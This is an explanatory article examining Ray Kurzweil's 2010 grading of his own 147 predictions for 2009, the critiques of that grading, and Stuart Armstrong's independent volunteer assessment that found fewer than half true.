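# Ray Kurzweil's 2010 grading of his own predictions for 2009

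## What did Kurzweil predict for 2009, and how did he reach 86 percent?

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), the American inventor and author Ray Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, his 1999 book on the future of computing. The book also describes the years 2019, 2029 and 2099. He judged 115 of the 147 predictions correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning that they had not come true by the end of 2009 but he expected them to within a year or a few years. Together that makes 127 of 147, or 86 percent.

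Kurzweil was an inventor before he was a forecaster. According to *Kurzweil, Ray*, a profile on management writer Tom Peters's website, he was the principal developer of the first software that could read print in any typeface and the first machine that read print aloud to blind people. He also developed an early orchestral synthesizer and the first large-vocabulary speech recognition product on the market. Kurzweil argues that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and around 1980 he started collecting data on how quickly technologies improve so that he could design products for the world as it would be when he finished them.

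He drew from that data what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price-performance and capacity of information technologies grow exponentially, along curves regular enough to predict. He argues that engineers use the latest technology to build the next one, so each gain speeds up the one after it. Any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. As it nears its limit, researchers come under pressure to find a replacement, which starts a new S-curve. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits replaced transistors. In his account, Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, is only the fifth stage of a trend that goes back to the 1890 US census.

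Kurzweil limits the law to information technologies, so it does not cover razors, to use his own example. It also cannot be used to predict which company or technical standard will win. A few of the 2009 predictions just extrapolate the curve, such as a $1,000 personal computer that performs a trillion calculations per second. Many more concern how people would read, study, shop, make music and fight wars. For those, Kurzweil also had to make assumptions about what people would want and buy, which could not be derived from the law.

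### Deciding what counts as a prediction

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described 2009 in the present tense, as if reporting from it, rather than in a numbered list of forecasts. A typical sentence is "Individuals primarily use portable computers", and a passage on schools has the words "Now in 2009". Anyone scoring the book must first divide this description into separate claims and decide which of them are predictions.

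The pieces differ greatly in what they commit Kurzweil to. Some give a quantity, such as the trillion calculations. Others describe a direction of change ("Cables are disappearing") or the absence of something, as when he writes that a satisfactory tactile environment for games is not yet available. Some are plain storytelling, such as the passage on computerized assistants, in which users' two favourite personalities are Maggie, supposedly a waitress at a café in Harvard Square, and Michelle, a stripper from New Orleans.

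Kurzweil divided his text into predictions unevenly. The passage with Maggie and Michelle has five sentences covering the assistants' abilities, their use as a main way to reach information services, an opinion poll and the job market for personality designers. He counted all of it as one prediction and graded it partially correct. Elsewhere he counted the clause "which also serves as her phone", the end of a sentence about personal computers, as a prediction by itself. Seven of the 147 entries begin mid-sentence like this, and he graded all seven correct.

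Counting the seven fragments separately has little effect on the score, though it may look like a way to inflate it. If each fragment is merged with the entry before it, and that entry keeps its grade, 120 of 140 predictions are correct or essentially correct, which still rounds to 86 percent. Dividing the whole chapter differently could change the score more. Stuart Armstrong, who later had volunteers grade the same predictions, divided the text into 172 statements.

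### From 108 predictions to 147

Readers were checking the book's predictions before 2009 began. In *Disappointment in the Future* (2008), an essay now on the discussion site LessWrong, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reproduced a list of them compiled by a member of another forum, ImmInst, and added that "right now it's not looking good". Michael Anissimov, who wrote the blog Accelerating Future, then reviewed the predictions that had failed.

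Kurzweil replied in a letter of 17 January 2010. He counted 108 predictions for 2009 and considered 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, for a total of 102, or 94 percent. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critical article in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE, printed these January numbers and called scoring his predictions difficult and contentious.

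The October essay answers the same kind of criticism at much greater length. Kurzweil accuses his critics of selection bias. He writes that one commentator listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the others that had come true. In response, he graded every prediction, but the total was now 147, and the share he claimed as correct had gone down.

| Kurzweil's grade | January 2010 | October 2010 | Change |
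|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct | 89 | 115 | +26 |
| Essentially correct | 13 | 12 | −1 |
| Neither | 6 | 20 | +14 |
| Total | 108 | 147 | +39 |
| Share correct or essentially correct | 94% | 86% | −8 points |

The book had not changed in those nine months, so the difference must come from how Kurzweil divided and graded it. He doesn't explain the difference, and he never mentions the count of 108 in the October essay. The seven fragments can account for at most seven of the 39 additional predictions, so most of the increase must come from whole sentences that he had earlier grouped together or left out.

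Splitting the January entries into smaller predictions also does not fully explain the new grades. If every piece had kept its old grade, the number of "essentially correct" predictions could not have fallen, but it went from 13 to 12. Kurzweil must have graded at least one passage differently, either because he reconsidered it or because a weak part was now graded separately.

The larger change was in the number of predictions Kurzweil left out of his claimed total, which rose from six in January to 20 in October. He graded 17 of the 20 "partially correct", and at least 11 of those verdicts must be new, because he had left out only six predictions in January. The January count had probably combined doubtful claims with sound ones, or skipped them, and the longer exercise identified them. If so, the 86 percent, though lower, is the more careful of his two figures.

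### How the grading works

The October essay is 146 pages long and sorts the 147 predictions into ten subject areas. Kurzweil quotes each prediction, grades it, and then discusses the evidence, mostly product announcements, news reports and market statistics. Further chapters cover his other writings, including ten predictions for 2010 from his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but none of these count toward the 86 percent.

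Counting the grades area by area confirms his totals:

| Area | Predictions | Correct | Essentially correct | Partially correct | Wrong | Share in the 86 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 26 | 19 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 85% |
| Education | 21 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 81% |
| Disabilities | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Communication | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Business and economics | 19 | 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 74% |
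| Politics and society | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 89% |
| The arts | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 90% |
| Warfare | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Health and medicine | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 82% |
| Philosophy | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All areas | 147 | 115 | 12 | 17 | 3 | 86% |

Warfare and philosophy both score 100 percent. Warfare does so only because three of its seven predictions, graded "essentially correct", count as correct. The four philosophy predictions are mostly about opinion, which makes them hard to get wrong. One is that there is renewed interest in the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation.

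Of the 20 predictions that Kurzweil graded partially correct or wrong, eight depend on machines that understand or produce speech, though they fall under different subject areas. He had expected people to dictate most of their text, students to talk to their computers, deaf people to read live transcriptions of conversation, and synthetic voices to sound fully human. Kurzweil worked in speech technology himself, and by his own grades, the book's predictions were most often too early in that field.

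"Essentially correct" is the hardest category to defend because it covers predictions that were false in 2009. For example, Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match the hardware capacity of the human brain, which he put at 20 petaflops, or 20 quadrillion calculations per second. In 2009 the IBM machine he cites ran at a little over one petaflop. IBM was building a 20-petaflop system, Sequoia, which it planned to start up in 2012. Kurzweil also predicted that students would typically own a tablet weighing under a pound. Apple's iPad came out in 2010 and weighed a pound and a half.

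Kurzweil offers two reasons for counting such cases. First, the book's predictions come a decade apart, for 2009, 2019 and 2029, so each date stands for a period more than for a single year. Second, he says, his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. In 2002 he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film that Kurzweil made, a computer character fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil asks whose vision was right, since Kapor had never objected that the date was four years too early.

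This argument is reasonable when two people disagree because they have very different expectations. It is less convincing for the 12 predictions, because Kurzweil does not show that anyone had put sub-one-pound tablets or 20-petaflop computers decades or centuries away. The grade also has no fixed limit on how late a prediction can be. He refers in one place to "the next year or couple of years" and in another to predictions "only a few years away", and he counts a delay of about ten years as wrong. If the 12 are not counted as correct, his score is 115 of 147, or 78 percent.

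Kurzweil graded 17 predictions "partially correct" because only some parts of each had come true, and he does not count them in the 86 percent. One of them was that virtually all communication would be digital and encrypted. He writes that communication was mostly digital by then, and often but not always encrypted.

He graded three predictions wrong:

- **Most text comes from speech.** The book has keyboards surviving in 2009 while people create most written language by speaking. Kurzweil thought this might plausibly come true within ten years. A nearly identical prediction in the computer section has the grade "partially correct".
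- **Intelligent roads.** Drivers on long journeys would let the car's guidance system lock onto sensors in the highway and then "sit back and relax". Kurzweil marked this "about ten years off" and pointed to Google's self-driving cars, which had by then covered more than 140,000 miles in traffic.
- **A trillion-dollar company.** The book places it west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason-Dixon Line. Kurzweil meant Microsoft, and he calls the prediction somewhat tongue-in-cheek. Microsoft was worth about a quarter of a trillion dollars when he graded it. He notes that PetroChina had briefly passed a trillion in 2007 and that Beijing is, in a sense, west of the Mississippi, but he did not take the point.

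Whether he was too generous with the other 144 is a separate dispute.

### Revisions and later use

The essay is dated October 2010, but Kurzweil kept revising it. The PDF in his online library includes the Dow Jones index for 16 December 2010 and a figure for American smartphone use from 1 December. It also gives Facebook's user count as over 800 million, a number the company announced only in September 2011. Another copy, Kurzweil's *How my predictions are faring* (2010), has a sentence near the start that the PDF lacks, in which he calls a comprehensive exercise of this kind "reasonably unique". Both copies give the same total of 147.

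Later articles changed the figure or broadened what it covered. In March 2012 Kurzweil defended the predictions again, against Alex Knapp of *Forbes*. *ray kurzweil claims 2009 predictions mostly inarguably accurate*, an article from the technology site The Verge that survives in a repost by techyes, put his claim at about 80 percent correct or essentially correct, which matches neither the 78 nor the 86 percent in the essay. Later that year Dominic Basulto wrote an article for the website Big Think headlined "Why Ray Kurzweil's Predictions Are Right 86% of the Time", which applied to Kurzweil's predictions in general a grade he had given to one book's predictions for one year.

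## Was Kurzweil too generous to himself?

### Kurzweil's defence

Kurzweil's main complaint is that critics pick out his misses. When Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions that seemed wrong, Kurzweil replied that it was unfair to single out seven when he had made 108, according to IEEE Spectrum. I think he is right, because seven failures out of 108 would be a very good record, and someone who sees only the seven cannot know that. He was also right to grade every prediction, as he did in October, and the evidence he prints lets anyone check the grades.

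Kurzweil also thinks that critics misread some of his words. He says he described translating telephones as "commonly used", which does not mean that everybody has one. He also objects to critics who take "personal computer" to mean only what shops sold under that name in 2009. He counts an iPod or a smartphone because it is a computer and serves one person. This argument is sound, because anyone who described a pocket device for making calls, finding directions and reading the web in the 1990s had foreseen the smartphone, even if he called it something else.

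His other arguments concern timing. He points to the decade-long gaps between the book's dates and to critics who expected far longer delays. In his 2012 reply to *Forbes*, quoted by techyes, he also says people forget what life was like when he wrote, without Wikipedia, social networks or blogs, and with mobile phones that were primitive and expensive. Opinion about the near future can also change quickly. According to Kurzweil, many observers in November 2009 still thought it would be a long time before people could dictate freely to a mobile phone. A month later, a dictation app was among the most popular free iPhone programs.

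The argument about hindsight concerns how bold the predictions were, but Kurzweil's grades are about whether they were true at the end of 2009. He may deserve credit for predicting in the 1990s that cars would drive themselves, but that doesn't make the prediction correct. In many entries, he reports facts that contradict the grade he gives.

### Products that existed but were not common

The book predicted that telephone communication in 2009 "routinely includes high-resolution moving images". Kurzweil graded this correct, although he writes that most US wireless carriers did not yet provide mobile video calling. He cites a one-way video service from AT&T, a two-way video phone introduced at a trade show in January 2010, and Apple's FaceTime, which came out that June. His best evidence is Skype, which had more than 22 million users online as he wrote. But he describes them as people who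 were able to make video calls if they had the equipment, and gives no figure for how many did. He also graded as correct a separate prediction that phone sex is more popular "now that phones routinely include" moving images, which relies on the same doubtful premise.

Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack layers of circuitry, would be "commonly used". In his January letter he defended this by saying that many if not most semiconductors were 3D chips. By October he claimed it only for camera sensors and for MEMS (microscopic mechanical devices such as motion sensors), but he kept the grade of "correct". John Rennie, the former *Scientific American* editor who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, called 3D circuits a niche product. He cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would make up about 25 percent of the memory market and 6 percent of the rest by 2015.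 Kurzweil also quotes a 6 percent forecast for 2015, but only for chips that use one newer stacking method.

Several other grades of "correct" have the same weakness:

- **Face recognition.** Computers would routinely have cameras and reliably identify their owners by face. Most notebooks did have cameras, but Kurzweil names only some Toshiba laptops that let users log in this way, and says such systems are "not widely used yet".
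- **Grammar checkers.** They would be "actually useful". In the study he cites, the best product repaired half of the 20 most common errors in English. The Windows versions of Microsoft Word from 2000 to 2007 repaired none.
- **Patient records.** Computer databases would hold patients' lifetime records. In a 2008 survey, 38.4 percent of office-based physicians used even a partial electronic system. Kurzweil replies that he never said the practice would be common, but a plain statement about how a society keeps its medical records normally describes the usual practice.

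Kurzweil read some of his other predictions more strictly. He had predicted that diagnosis would "almost always" involve a computer expert system, and he graded this partially correct because he could not yet say "almost always". He also marked down a prediction about software that improves writing style because it was debatable whether the software was "widely used". By that standard, he should also have marked down his predictions about video calls and 3D chips.

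Critics have sometimes been too strict. Kurzweil defended his prediction about computer displays built into eyeglasses by pointing out that some such systems existed, and Rennie objected. But Kurzweil had written only that these displays "are also used". Some US Army units had for several years used displays that project images onto the retina, so the grade of "correct" is fair.

### Stretched definitions

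Kurzweil predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, connected by "body LANs", or local networks, and he graded this "essentially correct". To get near a dozen, he imagined someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod or a headset, a PC and a printer, each containing one or more computers. He added that chips with two, four or eight cores would soon raise the total. A core is one of several processing units on the same chip, so this method can count a single new laptop as several computers. Rennie asked how many of these devices, apart from a phone and its earpiece, were networked together.

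He gave the same grade to the prediction that the average household would have more than a hundred computers. The research firm he cites put the average at about 30 per home, not including cars. Kurzweil adds three dozen for a car, which brings the total to about 66, so an average home would need two cars to pass 100. He had also written that most of the computers would be in appliances and built-in communication systems.

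The meaning of "portable computer" changes from one entry to another. Kurzweil cites sales of laptops, which have keyboards, to show that people "primarily use portable computers", but he counts music players, cameras and game players to show that "most portable computers do not have keyboards". He defends the wider count by pointing to the full passage, but that passage concerns devices that make phone calls, access the web, monitor the body and give directions, none of which an ordinary camera or music player did in 2009.

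He also graded as correct his claim that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence includes phones in shirt pockets and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets, but a device carried in a pocket isn't embedded in the clothing. His better evidence is a market researcher's figure of about 500 million processors for wearable products in 2009, though he doesn't say what those products were.

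Kurzweil's most consequential stretch may be his grading of the prediction that "at least half of all transactions are conducted on-line". He marked it correct mainly because of financial markets, above all currency trading, which averaged $3.2 trillion a day in 2007. At that rate, five days of trading exceed the US economy's output for the year. The predictions that follow this one are about people buying books, music and games over the internet, so most readers would expect ordinary purchases to matter. Kurzweil gives no figure for the share of purchases made online. His reading fits the word "all", but it makes the prediction nearly useless as a description of how people would shop.

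### Evidence for a different claim

In two further entries, Kurzweil's facts are true but do not support the prediction. In one, he predicted that most people would prefer to keep their private information "under their own physical control". In the survey he cites, 69 percent of online Americans used webmail, stored data online or used web-based programs. He graded the prediction correct because large majorities of users were worried about what companies might do with their data, but people can worry about a service and still prefer it to storing everything at home.

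He also predicted that bioengineered treatments would reduce the toll from cancer, heart disease and other illnesses. The US cancer death rate fell from 200.7 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 178.2 in 2007. But Kurzweil says better imaging was one major reason, and he expects the effect of new gene-based drugs to appear only in statistics after 2007. His case is stronger for heart disease, where he credits drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, some of which he calls early examples of bioengineering.

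Rennie noticed that the book also contains a much bolder version of the cancer prediction. In an imagined conversation, a character from the future tells Kurzweil that bioengineered treatments have eliminated most forms of cancer as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he had not been willing to predict that. Rennie called this "having it both ways".

### Continuous growth with occasional corrections

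Kurzweil predicted that the ten years before 2009 would bring "continuous economic expansion and prosperity", "despite occasional corrections". Given that qualification, he graded the prediction "clearly correct", although he was writing just after the worst of the 2008–09 recession. He argued that the US economy grew in every year except 2009 and was about a fifth larger at the end of the decade, after inflation.

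His own table gives a less favourable picture once population growth is taken out. Real output per person fell in both 2008 and 2009, and by 2009 it was lower than in 2005:

| Year | Real US output per person (2005 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 38,592 |
| 2005 | 42,697 |
| 2007 | 43,926 |
| 2008 | 43,714 |
| 2009 | 42,247 |

If the recession counts as a "correction", it is hard to say what would have made the prediction false. Almost any recession would count as long as the economy was larger at the end of the decade than at the start. A looser claim of long-run growth would have deserved the grade, but Kurzweil's prediction did not because it included the word "continuous".

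### Similar predictions with different grades

Kurzweil sometimes made nearly the same prediction twice, and three of these pairs have different grades:

| Prediction | Kurzweil's evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Most text comes from dictation (computers) | Dictation does not produce the majority of text | Partially correct |
| Most text comes from speaking (education) | Speaking does not produce most text | Wrong |
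| Supercomputers match the brain's 20 petaflops | An IBM machine at just over 1 petaflop | Essentially correct |
| Networks of idle computers match the brain | A network at 3.9 petaflops | Correct |
| People commonly use translating telephones | New smartphone apps | Essentially correct |
| Hearing people commonly use translating "listening machines" | One of the same apps | Correct |

The dictation grades don't affect the 86 percent, but they show how uncertain the line between "partially correct" and "wrong" is. Both entries also include the true statement that keyboards still exist, so under his usual rule both could have been graded "partially correct".

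The brain comparison is harder to defend. The network Kurzweil cites, Folding@home, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins fold, and it had reached only 19 percent of the capacity he assigns to the brain. He also cites an analyst's guess that Google's servers had 20 to 100 petaflops, but Google ran those machines for itself, and the prediction was about unused computing power on the internet.

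In the translation pair, the "listening machines" are devices that would let deaf people read what others are saying. Kurzweil graded the prediction about deaf people's use of them only partially correct because it was not yet "common". He graded the next prediction, that hearing people commonly used the same machines for translation, as correct. If he had given both predictions in each of the brain and translation pairs the lower grade, he would have had 113 correct predictions instead of 115. The 86 percent would not have changed, because "essentially correct" counts the same as "correct".

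### Kurzweil's own products as evidence

In the section on disabilities, seven of the ten entries cite products from Kurzweil's present or former companies. He discloses these connections, and a prediction is still true if the forecaster helped to bring it about. It would also be odd for him to leave the products out, since he had worked on reading machines for more than 30 years.

Kurzweil predicted that young children would "routinely" use software that reads print aloud until their own reading caught up. He graded this correct and described two products: Kurzweil 3000, from a company he had founded and later sold, and Blio, an e-reader that his newer company had just introduced. But he gave no number of children who used either, and a product's existence doesn't show how many people use it. He also predicted that studies would show the benefits of seeing and hearing text together, and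 cited studies by the company that made Kurzweil 3000. Those studies satisfy the prediction's wording, but independent research would be more convincing.

His personal experience can even suggest that a technology was rare. He predicted that virtual environments with "full visual realism" would have replaced the chat rooms of the 1990s, and graded this correct. Along with Skype and Cisco's conference rooms, he cites Teleportec, a system that projects a seemingly three-dimensional image of him to distant audiences. He says he is the only speaker in the world who has one in his own office.

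### Grades that hold up

Kurzweil also had a strong success with one of his own products. He predicted small, inexpensive, palm-sized machines that would read books, signs and displays aloud to blind people, and in 2008 his company introduced one that ran on a four-ounce mobile phone. He does not mention its price, so "inexpensive" is unproven, but the rest of the description fits closely.

Many grades outside his own field are sound too. Laptops outsold desktops worldwide for the first time in the third quarter of 2008, by 38.6 million to 38.5 million, and made up 60 percent of computers sold in 2009. Nearly all laptops made that year could connect to Wi-Fi, as he had predicted. People could download books, music, films and television programmes to portable devices, and Apple's iTunes Store had been the largest music seller in the United States since April 2008. Kurzweil was also right that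 household robots would exist without being fully accepted. The maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner had sold more than five million home robots by 2010.

These predictions are specific enough to check, and they came true on an ordinary reading of their wording. A list of bad grades, like a list of failed predictions, can mislead if it leaves out the rest.

### Rennie, Knapp and Kurzweil's replies

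Rennie wrote before the full essay was available, so he relied on Kurzweil's January letter. He wondered how the predictions of intelligent highways, falling cancer deaths and continuous growth could be consistent with a score of 94 percent. In October Kurzweil graded the highway prediction wrong and the other two correct.

Rennie's most damaging point is that Kurzweil complained of "myopic" readings of his words, yet defended many predictions by their exact wording. Kurzweil does the same in the October grades. When a critic says that cables have not disappeared, he answers that he wrote only that they "are disappearing". When the exact word is inconvenient, as with "embedded" or "keyboards", he asks for a broad reading. Either approach would be reasonable if he used it throughout, but choosing between them case by case raises his score.

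Rennie also argued that Kurzweil's clearest successes were often unoriginal. Admirers credit his 1990 book with foreseeing public use of the internet, but by 1987 the French already had almost three million terminals for Minitel, a national online service. This objection concerns how much credit Kurzweil deserves for correct predictions. Kurzweil objected to the article, especially to the word "foolproof". The magazine apologised in December 2010, explaining that an editor had inserted the word without Rennie's knowledge. It did not apologise for Rennie's arguments about the predictions.

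Alex Knapp went further in a *Forbes* article of 20 March 2012, "Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2009 Were Mostly Inaccurate". The New Atlantis, an American journal on technology and society, had planned a similar review and welcomed Knapp's, picking out his entry on the economy as a favourite. The passage Knapp quoted there says that advances in computing "have resulted in continued economic expansion", with no allowance for corrections. It does not appear among Kurzweil's 147 entries. On this point, at least, Kurzweil had graded a more cautious sentence than the one Knapp judged.

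Kurzweil replied the next day, and *Forbes* published his response in full. According to 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012), he called Knapp's title "blatantly inaccurate" and referred readers to his own report on all 147 predictions. The report answers the charge of ignoring his successes, but it can settle the dispute only for readers who accept its grades.

### How far the score could fall

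Leaving out the 12 "essentially correct" predictions lowers Kurzweil's score by only eight percentage points. Sixteen of the grades questioned above are plain "correct", and excluding those too would leave 99 of the 147 predictions, or 67 percent. A grader would have to reject 42 of the 115 plain "correct" grades, more than one in three, to bring the score below half. Armstrong's volunteers later judged well under half of the book's statements true. Although they divided the text differently, a difference that large must come mostly from predictions that Kurzweil considered already true, not from the few he admitted were late.

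## What did independent graders find for 2009?

### Armstrong's trial with ten predictions

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, first graded Kurzweil's predictions by himself. In 2012 he counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the book's chapter on 2009, chose ten at random and graded each paragraph as a whole. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and could not classify the last, as he recalled in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013).

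Armstrong was a fairly generous grader. He rated the paragraph on disappearing cables "weakly true" although his own office was full of them, and he accepted one prediction that had come true only after 2009. He marked the predictions about dictation and intelligent roads false. The paragraph he could not classify included a claim that the size of the underclass was stable. The underclass seemed to have grown by relative income but had shrunk by education. Armstrong refused to treat "stable" as a correct average of the two, because a more detailed claim would probably have been wrong.

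Ten predictions are a small sample, so he calculated how much he could infer from them. He started by assuming that every value of p, the share of all the predictions that were true, was equally likely. With five predictions judged true, four judged false and one unclassifiable prediction that could count as either, the probability of each p is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)⁵ + p⁶(1 − p)⁴. This distribution has a mean of just over 54 percent, and only about one percent of it lies above the 86 percent that Kurzweil claimed. The share above 86 percent rises to about six percent if the unclassifiable prediction and the most debatable false one are both counted as true.

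The calculation assumes that Armstrong's ten verdicts are correct, but a LessWrong commenter soon disputed them. He graded the same ten paragraphs and scored Kurzweil at 10 to 20 percent. For example, he marked the cable paragraph false because wired mice, printers and displays were still more common than wireless ones. He explained that Armstrong would call a paragraph weakly true if most of it was right, whereas he required every part to be basically right. He added that Kurzweil would do better if someone scored each sentence separately. Armstrong replied that he had thought his own grading too harsh. The two largely agreed about the facts, so most of the difference between Armstrong's 50 percent and the commenter's 10 to 20 percent came from how they graded paragraphs that were partly right.

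### How the volunteers worked

In late 2012 Armstrong asked for volunteers on LessWrong and on Reddit's futurology forum. He published his method in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* on 15 January 2013 and the results the next day.

This time he divided the chapter into 172 short statements, which avoids much of the trouble with mixed paragraphs. Eighteen people volunteered to grade them, and nine returned assessments. Each assessor graded the statements in a separate random order, so nobody could pick the easy or interesting ones. One assessor stopped after ten statements, and another, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172. The nine made 531 assessments in total, about three for each statement, on a five-point scale: true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false, and false.

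Assessors were told to judge whether a statement had come true in the United States by 2011. Armstrong allowed two years beyond Kurzweil's date because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of his ideas into a ten-year format. The extension covers many of the short delays for which Kurzweil had invented the grade "essentially correct". The iPad, for example, came out during those two years.

Armstrong's main test was whether a prediction would have been useful in 1999, meaning that someone who believed it then should have been able to do better in life than someone who did not. A prediction whose meaning becomes clear only afterwards fails this test, however well it seems to fit. His example was "Two mighty towers will fall", which sounds like the attacks of September 2001 but could equally refer to two failing institutions or to a film of Tolkien's book. Assessors had to decide for themselves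 what words such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and were not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt.

The graders were also not to mark a statement down for being obvious, so "Computers will get faster" counted as a true prediction. Armstrong's reason was that many things look obvious only in hindsight. The rule fits poorly with the test of usefulness, since hardly anyone in 1999 could have gained much by believing that computers would improve.

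A second group of volunteers, organised by Malo Bourgon, graded the statements on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points for good works. They could choose which statements to grade and could add a second opinion to someone else's verdict. They made 204 assessments, of which 33 were second opinions. The rest were first opinions, one for every statement except one that somebody had left out by mistake.

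### Fewer than half true

Armstrong reported that 42 percent of his assessors' verdicts were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent were "false" or "weakly false". On Youtopia, the figures were 30 and 57 percent. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later published the exact counts for the nine assessors in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014). Of the 531 verdicts, 228 were "true" or "weakly true", which rounds to 43 percent rather than 42.

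| Verdict | Nine assessors | Share | Youtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or weakly true | 228 | 43% | 30% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% | 13% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% | 16% |
| False | 172 | 32% | 41% |
| Share true, leaving out "cannot decide" | 228 of 473 | 48% | 34% |

Even on the reading most favorable to Kurzweil, which leaves out the undecided verdicts, fewer than half of each group's verdicts supported his predictions. His grades and the assessors' differ more sharply at the ends of the scale. Kurzweil graded 78 percent of his predictions fully correct and 2 percent wrong, while the nine assessors gave a plain "true" 27 percent of the time and a plain "false" 32 percent.

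Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct. A grader would have to reverse about 65 of those grades, roughly half, to bring the share down to 42 percent. This figure is rough because the statements Armstrong used are not the same as the predictions Kurzweil graded, but it indicates how far apart the gradings are.

The percentages are shares of the 531 verdicts, so a statement that several people graded counts several times. Schaefer alone supplied almost a third of the verdicts. Armstrong checked whether this mattered by calculating the results for each assessor and averaging the nine, which changed the percentages by about one percentage point. Dan Luu, a programmer who later graded Kurzweil's predictions himself, still considers the data too thin because most assessors covered less than half of the statements. That is a good reason to distrust the verdict on any single statement,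 but a weaker objection to the total, because the random order made each assessor's portion a fair sample of the chapter.

The 2014 paper treats the Youtopia result as less rigorous because the volunteers did not work in random order. But their freedom to choose statements cannot have distorted the selection much, because together they graded nearly all of them. A difference in the instructions may have mattered more. Armstrong told his nine assessors to judge each statement on its own, whether or not the ones around it were true. The Youtopia volunteers did not get that instruction, so some may have marked a statement false because the one before it was false.

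### Why the scores are so far apart

The gradings divide Kurzweil's text into predictions differently, which can substantially change the score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, primarily for long-distance travel, and added, "Local roads, though, are still predominantly conventional." One of the assessors marked the first statement false and the second true, although local roads were conventional only because intelligent roads had not arrived anywhere. Armstrong's trial had treated the whole passage as one prediction, which scored zero, whereas counting the two statements separately gives a score of 50 percent.

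LessWrong readers argued over whether the split was fair. One said that "A, though B" makes two separate claims, and that Kurzweil deserves credit for whichever is true. Another replied that the second sentence only clarifies the first, because anyone told that smart roads are mainly for long journeys already assumes that local streets are ordinary. The second sentence does seem to add little information. But any consistent rule will produce some cases like this one, and the assessor's answer was correct under Armstrong's instructions.

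Splitting a prediction into several statements can also lower a score. If three statements describe uses of a machine that nobody built, all three are false, where Kurzweil might have counted one miss. But the difference in counting can explain only part of the gap. If Armstrong's 25 additional statements were all false and all of Kurzweil's grades were correct, Kurzweil would still have been right on 127 of 172, or 74 percent.

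Ambiguity probably explains more of the gap between Kurzweil's grades and the independent ones. After finishing his trial, Armstrong read Kurzweil's own grading and found that it resolved nearly every unclear clause in Kurzweil's favour. He suggested that Kurzweil was bending the predictions, was reading them with hindsight, or had meant something other than what he wrote, but he did not think anyone could tell which. Armstrong's own rule was to resolve unclear clauses against Kurzweil, because a published prediction is an act of communication and the author is responsible for making it clear. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how far to rely on the next book, but it isn't neutral. Kurzweil gives full marks to a sentence that is true on one fair reading and false on another, while a strict assessor often gives it none.

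Some assessors may have had their facts wrong. One commenter pointed out that ordinary graders tend not to know about the newest products, while Kurzweil tends to think new products are more widespread than they are. These errors push the scores in opposite directions. The reader who had scored the ten predictions so strictly was about to mark one of them false because he did not know the technology existed, until he followed a link from Armstrong. The commenter who described these errors also suggested showing the assessors Kurzweil's evidence and seeing how many changed their minds. That would have helped separate disputes about facts from disputes about words. Only about a quarter of the assessments came with written comments, too few to settle the question from the existing data.

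The assessors also knew whose predictions they were grading. This could have raised or lowered their grades, since LessWrong and a forum for futurology attract both Kurzweil's admirers and his critics. Armstrong thought Kurzweil's name could not be hidden, because Kurzweil was famous and anyone searching for evidence would soon come across it. Several readers disagreed and proposed hiring people online who had barely heard of him. Another proposed giving some graders the opposite of each prediction, such as "Technology X will not be ubiquitous". If the shares agreeing with a prediction and with its opposite added up to more than 100 percent, the graders were too ready to agree. Armstrong's grading did not include this check.

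Delay, on the other hand, is a poor explanation for the gap, because the assessors had already allowed Kurzweil two extra years.

### What a percentage leaves out

Armstrong wrote that even 30 percent was much better than chance. When readers asked him what the chance rate was, he conceded that the comparison was a subjective impression. He said the predictions were too varied and ambiguous for any decent estimate of a base rate. A prediction about schools or warfare has no baseline comparable to the 50 percent for a coin toss, because it can usually be false in many more ways than it can be true.

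A score is weak evidence of skill without a baseline. A forecaster can raise it by adding safe predictions, and several of Kurzweil's successes look safe. One assessor named two of them, that China had emerged as a powerful economic player and that nanoengineering was not yet a practical technology. Both led to arguments. One reader was unimpressed by the China prediction because China already had the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and was growing faster than the six above it. Another replied that people had been just as confident about Japan shortly before its growth stopped. Armstrong recalled that many people in 1999 had expected great things of nanoengineering, which would make Kurzweil's caution a real success. Nobody could settle either point, because the people judging the difficulty of the predictions already knew the outcomes.

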